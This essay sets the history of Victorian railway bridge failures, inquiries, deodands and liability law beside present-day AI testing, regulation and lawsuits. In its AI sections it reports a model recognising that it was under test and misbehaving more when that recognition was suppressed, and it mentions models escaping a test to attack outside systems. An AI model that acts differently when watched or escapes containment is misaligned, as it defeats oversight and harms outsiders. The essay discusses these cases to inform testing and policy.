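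Next, James and Galton tested repeated loading with a revolving cam that pressed a bar down and suddenly released it. They found that cast iron could not take a third of its breaking weight repeatedly without damage. According to Velez, the Commission found that cast iron could fail in fewer than 900 cycles. Six trains crossed the Dee Bridge on 24 May before the one that fell, and at that rate the bridge would have carried more than a thousand since November. The trains ran on two tracks and did not load the girders as the cam loaded the bars, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they do show that the damage could build up within months.

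To test the effect of moving loads, James built a 90-foot track on scaffolding at Portsmouth naval dockyard. A two-axled carriage ran from the track across cast-iron bars. He and Galton made about 400 tests. The bars bent about as much at low speeds as they did under a stationary carriage, but sometimes bent up to three times as much at high speeds.

This was alarming, so the Commission tested real bridges at Ewell and Godstone, in Surrey, and found that speed had a far smaller effect. It concluded that speed hardly mattered for large bridges, and recommended allowing for it in bridges spanning less than 40 feet.

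The most important change in the Commission's 1849 report was a larger safety margin for cast-iron girders. The usual rule allowed a load of up to a quarter of the weight that would break the girder, and the Commission reduced this to a sixth. For a girder that broke at 60 tons, the permitted load fell from 15 tons to 10.

The report was weak on the design that had killed people, the trussed girder, which was cast iron reinforced with wrought iron. The Commission had done only preliminary tests on it and otherwise relied on what practising engineers told it. The jury had asked the Commission to condemn the principle or prove it safe, but the report only warned that trussed girders needed the greatest skill and caution.

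### What one heavy train could prove

The Dee Bridge had passed the usual kind of test. When it was new, three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it, a load far heavier than its ordinary traffic. It then carried trains for more than six months. If strength were a fixed quantity, this would have been good evidence that a lighter train could cross safely.

A single heavy load shows that a structure can carry that load once, in its condition that day. It does not reveal a crack that grows a little with each train, and it can even start one.

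The foundry also loaded the girders evenly in its tests, but in the finished bridge the timber deck rested on the inner edge of each girder's bottom flange, the projecting strip along its lower edge. Every train therefore twisted the girders as well as bending them.

Speed was a further difference, and Willis and the mathematician George Stokes worked on the theory of it. A load crossing a sagging beam follows a dip. At the lowest point the beam has to turn the load upwards again, so it pushes with more than the load's weight, just as a passenger feels heavier at the bottom of a dip in a road. When the effect is small, it increases the deflection at the centre by roughly this fraction:

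16 × S × v² ÷ (g × L²)

Here S is the deflection under the same load standing still, v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the span. The formula treats the beam as weightless and simply resting on its supports, and the train as a single weight moving at a steady speed.

For the Dee Bridge, suppose S is 4 inches (a third of a foot), the middle of the painters' measurements, and the speed is 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second. With a span of 98 feet and g at 32 feet per second squared, the fraction is about 0.03, so the girder would sag about 3 per cent further. For a bar 10 feet long that sags by one inch, the same speed gives about 80 per cent. That is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but it explains why the short, flexible dockyard bars behaved so much worse than the Surrey bridges and exaggerated the danger.

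By this formula, speed alone is unlikely to have broken the Dee Bridge. But it leaves out vibration and the pounding of an uneven engine, so the train's motion may have increased the strain on the girder by more than 3 per cent.

Modern engineers agree that the wrought-iron chains did not relieve the strain on the girder as intended, and that the added weight of the stone finally broke it. They disagree about how it broke. Grace's Guide blames the chains' high anchorages. The chains pulled from well above the girder, so a heavier load made them bend it further, adding to the strain. Pole had similarly argued in 1864 that the top of the girder was crushed. Other engineers, whose work Velez summarises, think the girder buckled by twisting.

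Another explanation is that the girder cracked at a decorative concave moulding, where the upright part of the casting met the flanges. Gagg and Lewis, also cited by Velez, loaded one side of the bottom flange on a plastic model of the girder and examined it in polarised light, which showed stress concentrated at the sharp corners of the moulding. They argue that a crack began there and grew as trains passed repeatedly, until the extra stone caused the girder to break. This fits both the months of safe use and the sudden break, although a model can only show where a crack was likely to start. Simmons and Walker had no theory of metal fatigue, but they had already concluded that traffic had been weakening the girder.

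### Brunel's objection to rules

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, called the inquiry "The Commission for stopping further improvements in bridge building". In a letter to it in March 1848, he argued that official rules would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement tomorrow" by turning present errors into law. He thought a busy engineer would give up a better design rather than keep fighting the rules, and that an incompetent one could follow every rule and still build something dangerous. He also feared that an official report would give hasty opinions the same authority as careful ones.

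Brunel wrote a year later that he never used cast iron if he could help it. But he could imagine someone learning to make large, flawless castings that would be safer than wrought iron, and a rule written in 1848 would then steer engineers towards the worse material. He thought competition between engineers and the pressure of public opinion were enough control.

Those controls had not stopped companies from building or starting more than a hundred bridges like the one at Chester. Competing engineers had defended the design after it failed, and the public learned of the danger from an inquest.

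The Commission also did much less than Brunel feared. Stephenson had told it that a collection of facts would be valuable but that rules would hamper the profession. It agreed that laws on the shape and proportions of iron bridges would be "highly inexpedient". The margin of one-sixth left engineers free to choose any shape, provided they could show what load would break it. Someone who invented a stronger girder would benefit immediately, because the rule would allow that girder to carry a heavier load.

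A numerical safety margin could still be applied to the wrong material. Within weeks of the inspectors receiving the report, the designer of the Torksey Viaduct accused Simmons of using the cast-iron margin on wrought iron, which Simmons denied. The Board of Trade later adopted a separate limit for wrought iron, a stress of 5 tons per square inch. It was slow to set one for steel, which delayed its use in railway bridges.

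But the wrought-iron limit also led to research, because it gave engineers a definite number to test and correct. In 1859 Captain Tyler, one of the inspectors, disagreed with the engineer William Fairbairn over whether a bridge met the limit. Fairbairn strengthened the bridge and offered to investigate the question if the government contributed £150. Between 1860 and 1862 he repeatedly loaded and unloaded wrought-iron girders, and found that 5 tons was ample but 7 was not safe. He also criticised the rule for not distinguishing stretching from squeezing.

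Cast iron never improved as Brunel had imagined it might. Wrought iron replaced it for large girders, mainly because of experiments that Stephenson, Fairbairn and Hodgkinson had begun in 1845 for the tubular bridges in north Wales. The Commission had little experience of wrought-iron girders to go on, so it gave no opinion on how they would last.

The older cast-iron bridges stayed in use. One fell under a goods train in Derbyshire in 1860, and another collapsed in Warwickshire the next year, killing the driver and fireman. In 1891 a cast-iron bridge broke under a Brighton express at Norwood Junction, in south London. A review of similar bridges recommended replacing them only after this failure, 44 years after the Dee collapse. The girders in these bridges had no wrought-iron chains, and hidden flaws in the castings were a common cause of failure. The Commission is therefore more open to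 criticism for leaving existing bridges alone than for restricting engineers.

### Testing AI models under working conditions

The evaluations that companies and governments run on AI models have the same basic problem as the foundry tests. A model answers questions or works through an artificial task, and the testers infer how it will behave with real customers, tools and computers.

The number of uses matters, as it did on the Dee. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the model will do it about ten times a day. Users also keep trying new ways round the safeguards, and a method that works once can spread, although the model does not wear out as a girder does.

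James's finding about thick castings also applies to AI testing. Short tasks can overstate a model's reliability on long ones, just as small bars can overstate the strength of thick castings. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in one step out of a hundred, it will complete a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time, but a 200-step task only about 13 per cent of the time. Testers therefore have to run a model for a full day to learn how it behaves over a day's unattended work.

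AI testers have to worry that a model will behave differently because it is under test, a problem that engineers testing girders in 1847 did not have. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations produced by an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. Good results in an obviously artificial test may therefore be partly due to its artificiality.

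The opposite mistake can be worse. In the Anthropic incidents, a tester who read only the models' instructions would have thought the models could not reach real systems.

More realistic tests are an obvious answer, but they can hurt people. Simmons could load a bridge with rails and keep passengers off it. The UK AI Security Institute did not manage to protect outsiders in the same way when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. Testers need convincing copies of real systems, properly cut off from the originals, and such copies are expensive to build.

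They also need an equivalent of the Ewell and Godstone bridges, where the Commission discovered that its laboratory experiments at Portsmouth had overstated the danger. For AI, this means checking predictions made before release, which could err in either direction, against records of actual use. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows that a company can do this on a large scale. Such a search would be more informative if the company first published how often it expected each kind of misconduct, so that outsiders could see how well the tests had predicted behaviour.

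Technical standards for AI are still at an early stage. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. European standards bodies have been writing detailed standards to support the EU AI Act, but they fell behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

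Brunel's objection applies more strongly to AI than it did to bridges, because an AI test can go out of date within months. A law that named particular tests or passing scores would soon be preserving mistakes from the year it was passed. Standards could instead govern how companies test their models, without dictating how to build them. They could require a company to test the version it will release, with the tools that version will have, to report how many times it ran each test, and to disclose when the model appeared to recognise a test.

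The Commission's one-sixth margin is harder to copy for AI. An engineer could break a girder, measure the load and divide by six. AI testers have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to causing a disaster, so a numerical margin would imply false precision. For now, a developer can only act early, for instance by adding safeguards when a model does well on tests of skills that precede a dangerous ability.

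### Who could order a survey of AI companies

The circular of 1847 is worth copying because regulators sent it without waiting for the research. They asked every company whether its bridges had the same weakness, and told the companies what to do in the meantime.

AI companies can also have weaknesses in common. Once Anthropic had traced its incidents to tests from one outside firm, the natural next step would have been to ask every other developer whether it used that firm's tests, and to disconnect those tests from the internet until someone had checked their settings.

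In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission probably comes closest to having the power to ask. It can order companies to answer questions for a general study without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. But its staff are not specialists in containing AI models.

The European AI Office is better placed because the AI Act lets it demand information from any developer of general-purpose models covered by the Act, and fine one that refuses. If the Office's own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Such a requirement resembles an order to prop up a bridge, but it follows an examination of a particular model, whereas Strutt's advice went to every railway company.

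A law written for this purpose would let a regulator order every developer to answer a specific technical question within days, and to take a temporary precaution until the regulator had the answers. The regulator should be able to do this without first proving that a particular company is at fault, and should publish which companies have replied. Strutt got answers from most of the railways by asking politely, but a dangerous bridge could just as easily have belonged to one that did not reply.

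## Forfeits, compensation and liability for deaths

Inspectors could only advise railway companies, but courts could order them to pay compensation. Until 1846, courts did this when passengers were injured but not when they were killed.

An injured passenger could win damages by proving that the company had been negligent. If the passenger died, the right to sue ended and any lawsuit already under way stopped, leaving the family to pay its costs as well as the doctor's bills. Since *Baker v Bolton* (1808), judges had also refused to give relatives a claim of their own.

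In October 1841 an accident near Haywards Heath, on the Brighton line, injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the company and won, according to a December 1842 newspaper report in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). The servants' families could not sue. Hansard records that in February 1842 William Ewart, an MP, asked the Attorney-General whether the government meant to change the law, and the Attorney-General replied that he knew of no such plan.

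### The revival of the deodand

Inquest juries had long been able to declare an object involved in a death a deodand. The owner then forfeited it or its value to the Crown, or to a local lord who held the Crown's right. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a man who climbed into a church belfry in 1272 to look for pigeons and fell to his death. The jury declared the ladder he had climbed, worth sixpence, a deodand, although he had not fallen from it.

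Juries could therefore use a deodand to express an opinion. The Spectator reported that in 1840 one jury set a deodand of £10 on a steam carriage that had crashed in a London street, to show its disapproval of such vehicles on ordinary roads. A train was worth far more than a steam carriage, and an old rule allowed juries to count everything whose movement had contributed to the death, which could include the engine and all its carriages. A legal magazine quoted by Kirton-Darling noted that deodands rose during 1840 from £500 to £800 and then £2,000.

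Families sometimes received the money forfeited as a deodand, but they had no right to it. A jury could also use the threat of a deodand to bargain, as one apparently did in 1833 to make a shipowner support a dead man's widow.

### Sonning Cutting

At about 4:30 am on 24 December 1841, a Great Western goods train left London for Bristol with nearly forty passengers, mostly stonemasons going home for Christmas. They sat in open third-class carriages between the engine's tender and a long line of wagons, which The Spectator described as heavily laden. Shortly before seven, in a deep cutting at Sonning, near Reading, the engine ran into earth that had slid across the track after heavy rain. The wagons crushed the carriages against the tender. Eight people died there and a ninth died in hospital.

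The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death with a deodand of £1,000, and a second jury added £100 for the man who died in hospital. The first jury blamed the company for putting passengers so close to the engine and for failing to keep a proper watch on the cutting.

Brunel, the company's engineer, had told the inquest that the passengers were in the safest place, because other trains sometimes ran into the back of luggage trains. He had a point, since collisions of roughly that kind had been common the winter before. But the company could have avoided both dangers, at some expense, by carrying these passengers in a train without heavy wagons.

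The company's defence on the watchman was weaker. Thomas Wakley, an MP and coroner, told the Commons that the watchman had to be there only in time for a later train, which left London at six. According to UK Parliament's record, Charles Russell, the company's chairman and also an MP, replied that nobody could watch all 118 miles of line and that there had been no reason to fear danger at that spot. Yet one of the company's men had testified that earth had slipped there two or three weeks earlier. The company had kept a night watch, then ended it after repairing the slip.

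The official accident report put more emphasis on the carriages. According to *Preferred in Finer Weather* (2011), it named their lack of protection as a main cause of the deaths, because the impact had thrown many passengers out. In January 1842 the Railway Department asked every company whether it ran passenger carriages in trains with luggage wagons, according to Tring Local History Museum's *The Train Now Departing*. The department's review of the year, reproduced on The Victorian Web, said that the accident would probably not have happened without the bad weather. That may have been true of the landslip, but the company had decided where the passengers sat and what protection they had.

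The Great Western never paid either deodand, because it had both overturned on appeal. *The Times* had reported that the friends of each of the dead would get £100, and several of these friends petitioned Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, who stood to receive the money. He warned that it might not be his to give. Kirton-Darling notes that the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

The department's inquiry had more effect than the jury's £1,000 forfeit. It led to an Act of 1844 that required most passenger companies to run at least one cheap train a day with seats and enclosed carriages. Companies could still use open carriages on other trains, and some did until the early 1870s.

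### The two Acts of 1846

After an accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, Wakley found that the company had continued to employ one of the men responsible despite his earlier serious misconduct, and the jury imposed a deodand of £2,000. To help it survive an appeal, Wakley had the Attorney-General and another leading lawyer check the paperwork, but the Court of Queen's Bench quashed the deodand. He told the Commons in July 1846 that the court had treated the document as "almost worse than waste paper", according to Hansard.

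Lord Campbell, a former Attorney-General, had by then brought two Bills into the House of Lords, one to abolish deodands and the other to let families claim damages for a death. Similar Bills had failed the year before. Opening the debate in April, he said the law allowed no compensation for a death because life was considered too valuable to price, so no damages were owed for the worst negligence. According to Hansard, he also warned that a single railway company was said to command eighty votes in the Commons.

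In May he said that a railway company would be sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg, because he could sue, but would "not care one farthing" if it killed him. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands a remnant of a "barbarous and absurd law", but also the only existing safeguard against deaths from reckless conduct. According to Hansard, Denman therefore argued that abolishing them made the compensation Bill more necessary.

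Denman's own court, the Queen's Bench, had made that security nearly worthless against railways. When the Commons passed the Bills in August, the government said the court had quashed recent deodands in almost every case. According to Hansard, another speaker put the Crown's income from all deodands at £700 or £800 a year, less than the Sonning jury had tried to take from one company.

Some of the objections were practical. An MP familiar with the northern coalfields pointed out that a single explosion could kill ninety men, and asked whether the mine's owners would face eighty or ninety lawsuits. Another thought it odd that a railway company should pay much more for a passenger with £10,000 a year than for an artisan killed in the same accident. James Stuart Wortley feared that the poor would lose a cheap remedy and have to go to court instead. He wanted a select committee to examine the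 question, but the Commons rejected this by 51 votes to 6.

An Act of 18 August abolished deodands, and the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* followed on 26 August. Campbell said he wanted it to prevent accidents as well as support families. He told the Lords that if companies used poor equipment or unskilled staff out of "false economy", juries could award enough in damages to teach them a lesson (Hansard).

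### What a family had to prove

A family had to show that a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" had caused the death, and that the victim could have sued over it if they had lived. The victim's executor or administrator had to bring the claim within a year. The jury divided the damages among the victim's spouse, parents and children, including grandparents, grandchildren and step-relations.

An article of 1861 from Charles Dickens's magazine, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, thought the Act too gentle with the companies. It and Kirton-Darling between them identify several kinds of people who received little or nothing:

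- other relatives, such as a niece who had depended entirely on her uncle
- families who had suffered grief but no financial loss
- families of people whose own carelessness had contributed to their deaths
- families too poor to go through probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's estate
- most families of railway workers

The courts treated a worker as having accepted the dangers of the job, including mistakes by colleagues. If a signalman's error caused a collision, a dead passenger's family could claim compensation, but a dead engine driver's family usually could not. Companies also had a reason to blame dead workers, as their reports for 1856 usually did, because a victim's own carelessness would have defeated a claim even without the special rule for workers.

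Because damages replaced lost income, the Act also gave companies less reason to protect poorer passengers than richer ones. If the stonemasons had died at Sonning after 1846, their families could have claimed damages, but much less than the family of a rich first-class passenger.

### Whether damages made companies more careful

In theory, a company that has to pay for its accidents will pay for any precaution that costs less than the damages it is expected to save. Two figures from the period show how this could work. In 1853, a company settled the claims from one accident for £7,300, including £3,000 for a widow and her children, according to Dickens Journals Online. In 1861, the signalman involved in a fatal collision at Kentish Town, in London, was nineteen and earned 14 shillings a week, about £36 a year. He worked fifteen and a half hours one day and ten the next.

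Suppose such a boy, working alone, has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that costs £7,300 in claims. A second signalman at the same wage would let both rest and reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000. The company's expected payments would fall from £73 a year to £7.30.

| Who would be hurt | Claims that succeed | Expected saving per year | Worth £36 to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | All | £66 | Yes |
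| Passengers | Half | £33 | No |
| Only the company's workers | None | £0 | No |

The probabilities are invented, and the sums leave out the cost of wrecked trains and lost customers, which also gave companies a reason to be careful. The second signalman would prevent the same number of accidents in all three cases, but the company's incentive to employ him depends heavily on whether claims succeed.

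The £7,300 in payments was only about a year's revenue from three miles of average line, so a large company could absorb the cost of an occasional accident of this size without much trouble.

Some evidence suggests that companies noticed the cost. In 1860 a rail broke at Hatfield and killed a man with a wife, nine children and an income of almost £4,000 a year. The rail had been cracked at both ends, and the company had turned it over and put it back. His family won their claim, and by the following year railway boards were campaigning against the Act. Dickens's magazine said the Act had taught the companies some sharp lessons, but they were still tempted to see running risks as the "best economy".

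The campaign shows that damages hurt companies financially, but not that they prevented accidents. A company could respond to an expensive verdict by replacing its old rails or by lobbying to change the law. A better test would be whether deaths among passengers, which the Act had made expensive for companies, fell faster than deaths among workers, for which companies still paid little. The early figures for workers are too incomplete for that comparison. The Kentish Town signal box suggests that at least one company still employed too few staff after fifteen years of liability.

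The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 eventually required railway companies and some other employers to pay fixed compensation for accidents at work, generally whether or not the employer had been negligent. The payments were modest, but a company could no longer avoid them by blaming a colleague of the dead worker.

### Lawsuits over AI models

AI companies now face claims like those of 1846. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. This defence resembles one used by Victorian railway companies, although American courts today often reduce damages for a victim's own fault instead of refusing them.

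By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October; Florida had sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

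These cases may already have had some effect. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. It was also facing much bad publicity, so the threat of damages might not have been the main reason.

A family with a saved conversation has unusually good evidence of what the product did, but it still has to persuade a court that the conversation caused the death, when many other things could have contributed. A state suing under consumer-protection law can often avoid this question, because it can seek penalties for misleading the public without tying them to a particular death. Like a deodand, such a penalty generally goes to the public authorities rather than the bereaved. But a statute defines the offence and usually limits the amount, so the penalty should be harder to overturn than the £1,000 deodand imposed by the Sonning jury.

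European Union law is about to become more favourable to injured people. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but need not show that the developer was negligent. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that appears likely.

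The directive addresses the weakness of the 1846 Act, under which a family had to prove negligence when the witnesses were mostly the company's own staff. It covers harm such as death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims outside the directive still depend on each country's rules about fault.

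### Harms too large or too scattered to sue over

A railway accident had a time, a place and a list of victims, but harm from AI can be spread thinly across many people. If an AI model gives ten million people slightly bad financial advice that costs each of them $20, they lose $200 million in total, but hardly anyone will notice and nobody will find it worth suing alone. Group actions and attorneys general can combine small claims if somebody discovers the pattern. Harm can also be impossible to trace. A company whose computers have been broken into may never learn that an AI model did it, or whose model it was.

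Liability also gives a company less incentive to prevent harms too large for it to pay for in full, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most the company's $500 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million. A precaution that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would save the world $5 billion but the owners only $250 million, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it. This problem hardly arose with railway accidents, because even a very bad one cost a large company a small part of its revenue.

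Insurance could help by making a company pay for part of the risk in advance, at a price that depended on its precautions. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance became available in January 2026. Insurers can cope with one expensive mistake by one customer, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. People who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025 said OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for newer AI risks, though another said the figure was much lower. Either amount would cover only a tiny part of the losses in the example.

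In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make AI companies pay for the risks they take before a catastrophe happens, while they still have the money. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The Hugging Face hack might qualify, since it apparently did limited damage but showed that models could escape from a test and attack outsiders.

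The amount would be hard to set because a jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a hack that cost its victim $1 million would usually lead to a total payment of no more than $10 million. Judges overturned the railway deodands partly because juries had used a small legal power to punish a large danger, and without legislation, courts could easily overturn Weil's damages for the same reason.

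The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would remove some disputes about fault. But it could not make a company pay more than it owns. For the largest risks, a government would have to require precautions directly, or refuse to let a company take the risk until it could show who would pay for the harm.

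## Government review of railway projects and the influence of investors in Parliament

Courts could make a company pay for a death, and inspectors could delay a line's opening, but only after Parliament had approved the railway. For one session, in 1844–45, the government also tried to advise Parliament on which railways to approve, and gave the work to the department responsible for railway safety.

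### Seven subjects for the Railway Board

In 1844 a Commons select committee chaired by Gladstone recommended that the Board of Trade examine every railway Bill before Parliament considered it. The committee listed seven subjects for review, which a member read out in a debate recorded in Hansard. Public safety came first, and the other six concerned law, competition and routes. For instance, officials were to look for mergers, and for branch lines that an existing company had proposed only to keep a newcomer out. They could say which of two competing lines seemed better, but they were never to recommend outright that Parliament approve a railway, and they had to leave landowners' claims alone.

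The government reorganised the Railway Department to review railway projects. The new Railway Board had five members: Lord Dalhousie, who presided, and the officials George Porter, Samuel Laing, Captain O'Brien and General Pasley, the inspector-general of railways.

Dalhousie described the Board's procedure to the Lords in February 1845, according to Hansard. The department's officers first reported on a scheme's public benefits, likely traffic and engineering difficulties. Dalhousie added his own opinion, the papers went to the other members, and the Board met to decide. It called no witnesses. Companies could state their case in person and object to a rival's scheme, but they usually could not return to repeat their arguments. The Board was receiving papers on railway schemes at a rate of 9,000 a year.

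The Board started on the schemes in the second week of December 1844. Gladstone told the Commons that the job needed people who could work at it from morning till night for four or five months (Hansard). With nearly 250 schemes to consider, the Board had to decide about two every working day. Colonel Sibthorp, an MP who disliked railways, said that five angels from heaven could not have done the work in the time. The Commons committees that examined the Bills afterwards spent longer on each one. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) finds that half of the committees sat for eight days or more, on an average of between four and five Bills.

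### Twenty-five level crossings

The committee listed safety first, but the Board does not seem to have given it priority in its reports. In April 1845 Viscount Howick examined the Board's report on the Kentish and South-Eastern lines. He told the Commons that the recommended route would cross 25 public roads on the level, including four streets in the crowded town of Deptford, and that the Board had mentioned none of these crossings. Yet in a report on some Scottish lines, the Board had drawn attention to a single crossing on a road out of Glasgow. Howick also complained that the Board had not pointed out in the Kentish report where a long line would join a shorter one with less traffic and use part of it as a main route. The 1844 committee had specifically asked for warnings about this.

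Howick had supported the new system, and he agreed with the Board's conclusions in many cases, perhaps most. According to Hansard, Sir George Clerk, who replied for the Board of Trade at the end of the debate, did not dispute the number of crossings.

The members evidently spent much of their effort on fares, gradients and whether competition between railways benefited the public. In one report they compared ordinary locomotives with the experimental atmospheric system, which moved trains by air pressure. Pasley, the only engineer among the five, also had to inspect new lines and investigate accidents.

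The South-Eastern case suggests what a review at this stage could have achieved. To win the Board's support, the company offered lower fares, third-class carriages with protection from the weather, and an electric telegraph along the whole line, none of which the Board could have ordered. A company will agree to a lot before Parliament has passed its Act, and the Board might have used the same opportunity to ask for bridges at Deptford.

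### Locked boxes and 204 shares

The Board's opinion could make investors a lot of money. Three companies wanted to build a line from London to York, and Howick estimated that a decision in favour of any one of them would earn its shareholders between £1 million and £2 million.

Dalhousie therefore took elaborate precautions. The papers on each scheme travelled between Board members in a locked box, which had only one key besides the master key that Dalhousie wore round his neck. A member of the Board, instead of a clerk, wrote out each decision for the *London Gazette*, the government's official newspaper. The editor received it too close to four o'clock for anyone to reach the Stock Exchange before it closed.

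Many people still believed that decisions leaked. The most specific allegation came from Denison, an MP connected with the London and York company. The Board had announced on a Tuesday that it would report against his line. Denison said that the news was circulating in the City on the Saturday before, along with the correct result for two rival lines, and that he could prove it with letters written that day. Clerk answered that share prices had moved because the two rivals had agreed to merge, which everyone knew the day before the announcement. The merger could explain Monday's trading but not the Saturday letters, if Denison really had them.

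People could also guess a decision by innocent means. Speculators could study the Board's first few announcements and work out what it liked. Another MP pointed out that the Board's members could hardly question a company's representatives without showing which way they were leaning.

The other main accusation concerned Captain O'Brien, whose brother William managed the South-Eastern. Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that William had bought 204 of the company's shares on 17 December. The broker could not supply them all at once, so under Stock Exchange rules a notice went up naming him as the buyer. Traders saw the name, and within days the premium on the shares rose from 13½ to 38 or even 48, according to Hansard. If these figures were in pounds, a rise to 38 would have gained William about £5,000.

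Brougham said he did not suspect either brother of collusion. Dalhousie said that Captain O'Brien had sold all his own railway shares by 2 September, three months before the Board considered any scheme, and had taken as little part as possible in the South-Eastern decision. All the members denied on their honour that they had told anyone anything, and nobody in these debates produced evidence that they had.

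The purchase had raised the price anyway, because traders assumed that the manager's brother must have told him something. Captain O'Brien had also attended the meeting. A rumour spread that one member had abstained and that Dalhousie had settled the matter with a casting vote. Some people evidently thought the abstainer was O'Brien, while the MP Charles Wood had heard that it was the Board's only engineer. Dalhousie and Clerk both refused to say whether there had been a vote. They were following the custom of other government boards, but their refusal allowed the rumour to persist.

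### Why the reports stopped

Many MPs objected more to the Board's existence than to leaks. A standing order required each committee on a railway Bill to say which of the Board's recommendations it had rejected, and to give reasons if there were competing lines. Thomas Duncombe asked whether MPs were now to be the Board's puppets. He was especially angry about a circular in which the department claimed "supervision" of Bills passing through Parliament. Clerk replied that the 1844 committee had itself used the word.

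The complaint about fairness had more substance. A company could not see what its rival had told the Board, so it could not correct mistakes. The Board also announced its decisions in the *Gazette* two or three months before it published the reasons. Howick thought the reports read like the work of a clever advocate because the members already had a public decision to defend when they wrote them, and so passed quickly over anything that counted against it.

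Peel defended the early announcements, arguing that if the Board had kept 100 or 150 decisions secret until its reports were ready, some would certainly have leaked. Gladstone admitted that the reports were longer and more decisive than the 1844 committee had intended, but he said that public hearings would bring back the delay and expense that everyone complained about in Parliament. Both had a point, since the Board had so many schemes to review and so little time that it could hardly have been quick, secret and fair to every company.

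Peel had also announced that the government would not press Parliament to follow the reports. This reassured MPs, but it meant ministers would not defend the Board when it became unpopular.

In July 1845 Dalhousie told the Lords that the Board of Trade would no longer report on the merits of railway schemes. He cited the feeling that Parliament had shown during the session. Promoters would still send in their plans and Bills, and the Board could comment on particular clauses. Hansard records the figures he gave in the Board's defence:

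- The Board had reported on 247 schemes, covering nearly 8,000 miles.
- Promoters had withdrawn 58, and another 19 had failed to comply with Parliament's procedural rules.
- That left 160, of which the Commons had decided 151.
- The Commons had directly reversed the Board on six, all part of one dispute over the gauge, or width between the rails.
- It had departed from the Board's opinion on nine others, because circumstances had changed or the companies had compromised.
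- It had fully confirmed 123.

The printed figures do not add up. Subtracting 58 and 19 from 247 leaves 170, not 160, and 15 disagreements plus 123 confirmations make 138, not 151. The reporter may have misheard, because both totals would be correct with 68 withdrawals instead of 58 and 136 confirmations instead of 123. The Commons confirmed the Board's opinion in 81 per cent of the 151 cases it decided if there were 123 confirmations, and in 90 per cent if there were 136.

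Dalhousie took this as proof that the Board had judged well. But Brougham had warned in February that Parliament would follow the reports exactly, because they came from part of the government and the government's majority would vote with it. The figures fit his explanation equally well.

Comparing 1845 with 1846 gives a little evidence about the effect of the Board's reports. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, counts 121 Acts from 249 schemes in 1845, when Parliament had the reports, and 272 from 558 in 1846, when it did not. The success rate was 49 per cent in both years, so the reports may have affected which railways Parliament approved more than how many. They may also have kept standards up, because promoters had put together many of the 1846 schemes in a hurry at the height of the boom, and Parliament still passed as large a share of them.

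Historians disagree about whether Parliament should have kept the reports. Mark Casson has designed an alternative network of 13,000 miles that he thinks would have served Britain in 1914 as well as the 20,000 miles it had, and he blames much of the waste on the 1845 decision. If he is right, better project review would also have been a safety measure, because it would have left less line to inspect.

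Odlyzko doubts that the Board could have achieved this. It could judge only the schemes that promoters brought to it, and its members probably shared the fashion for straight lines between big cities, which proved to be expensive mistakes. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting of engineers that government planners would have built even more such lines, and none of the leading engineers present is recorded as disagreeing. Odlyzko is probably right about the 1840s, but his argument is about officials planning routes and doesn't apply to having them count the level crossings in a proposed scheme.

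### MPs with railway shares

Railway companies had supporters in Parliament. George Bankes told the Commons in 1845 that one company boasted of a hundred votes there, and Lord Campbell mentioned eighty the next year, but neither figure was based on a count. Robert Wallace counted the railway directors and shareholders on the Commons committees that considered railway policy, and found two in 1837, three in 1840 and twelve in 1844.

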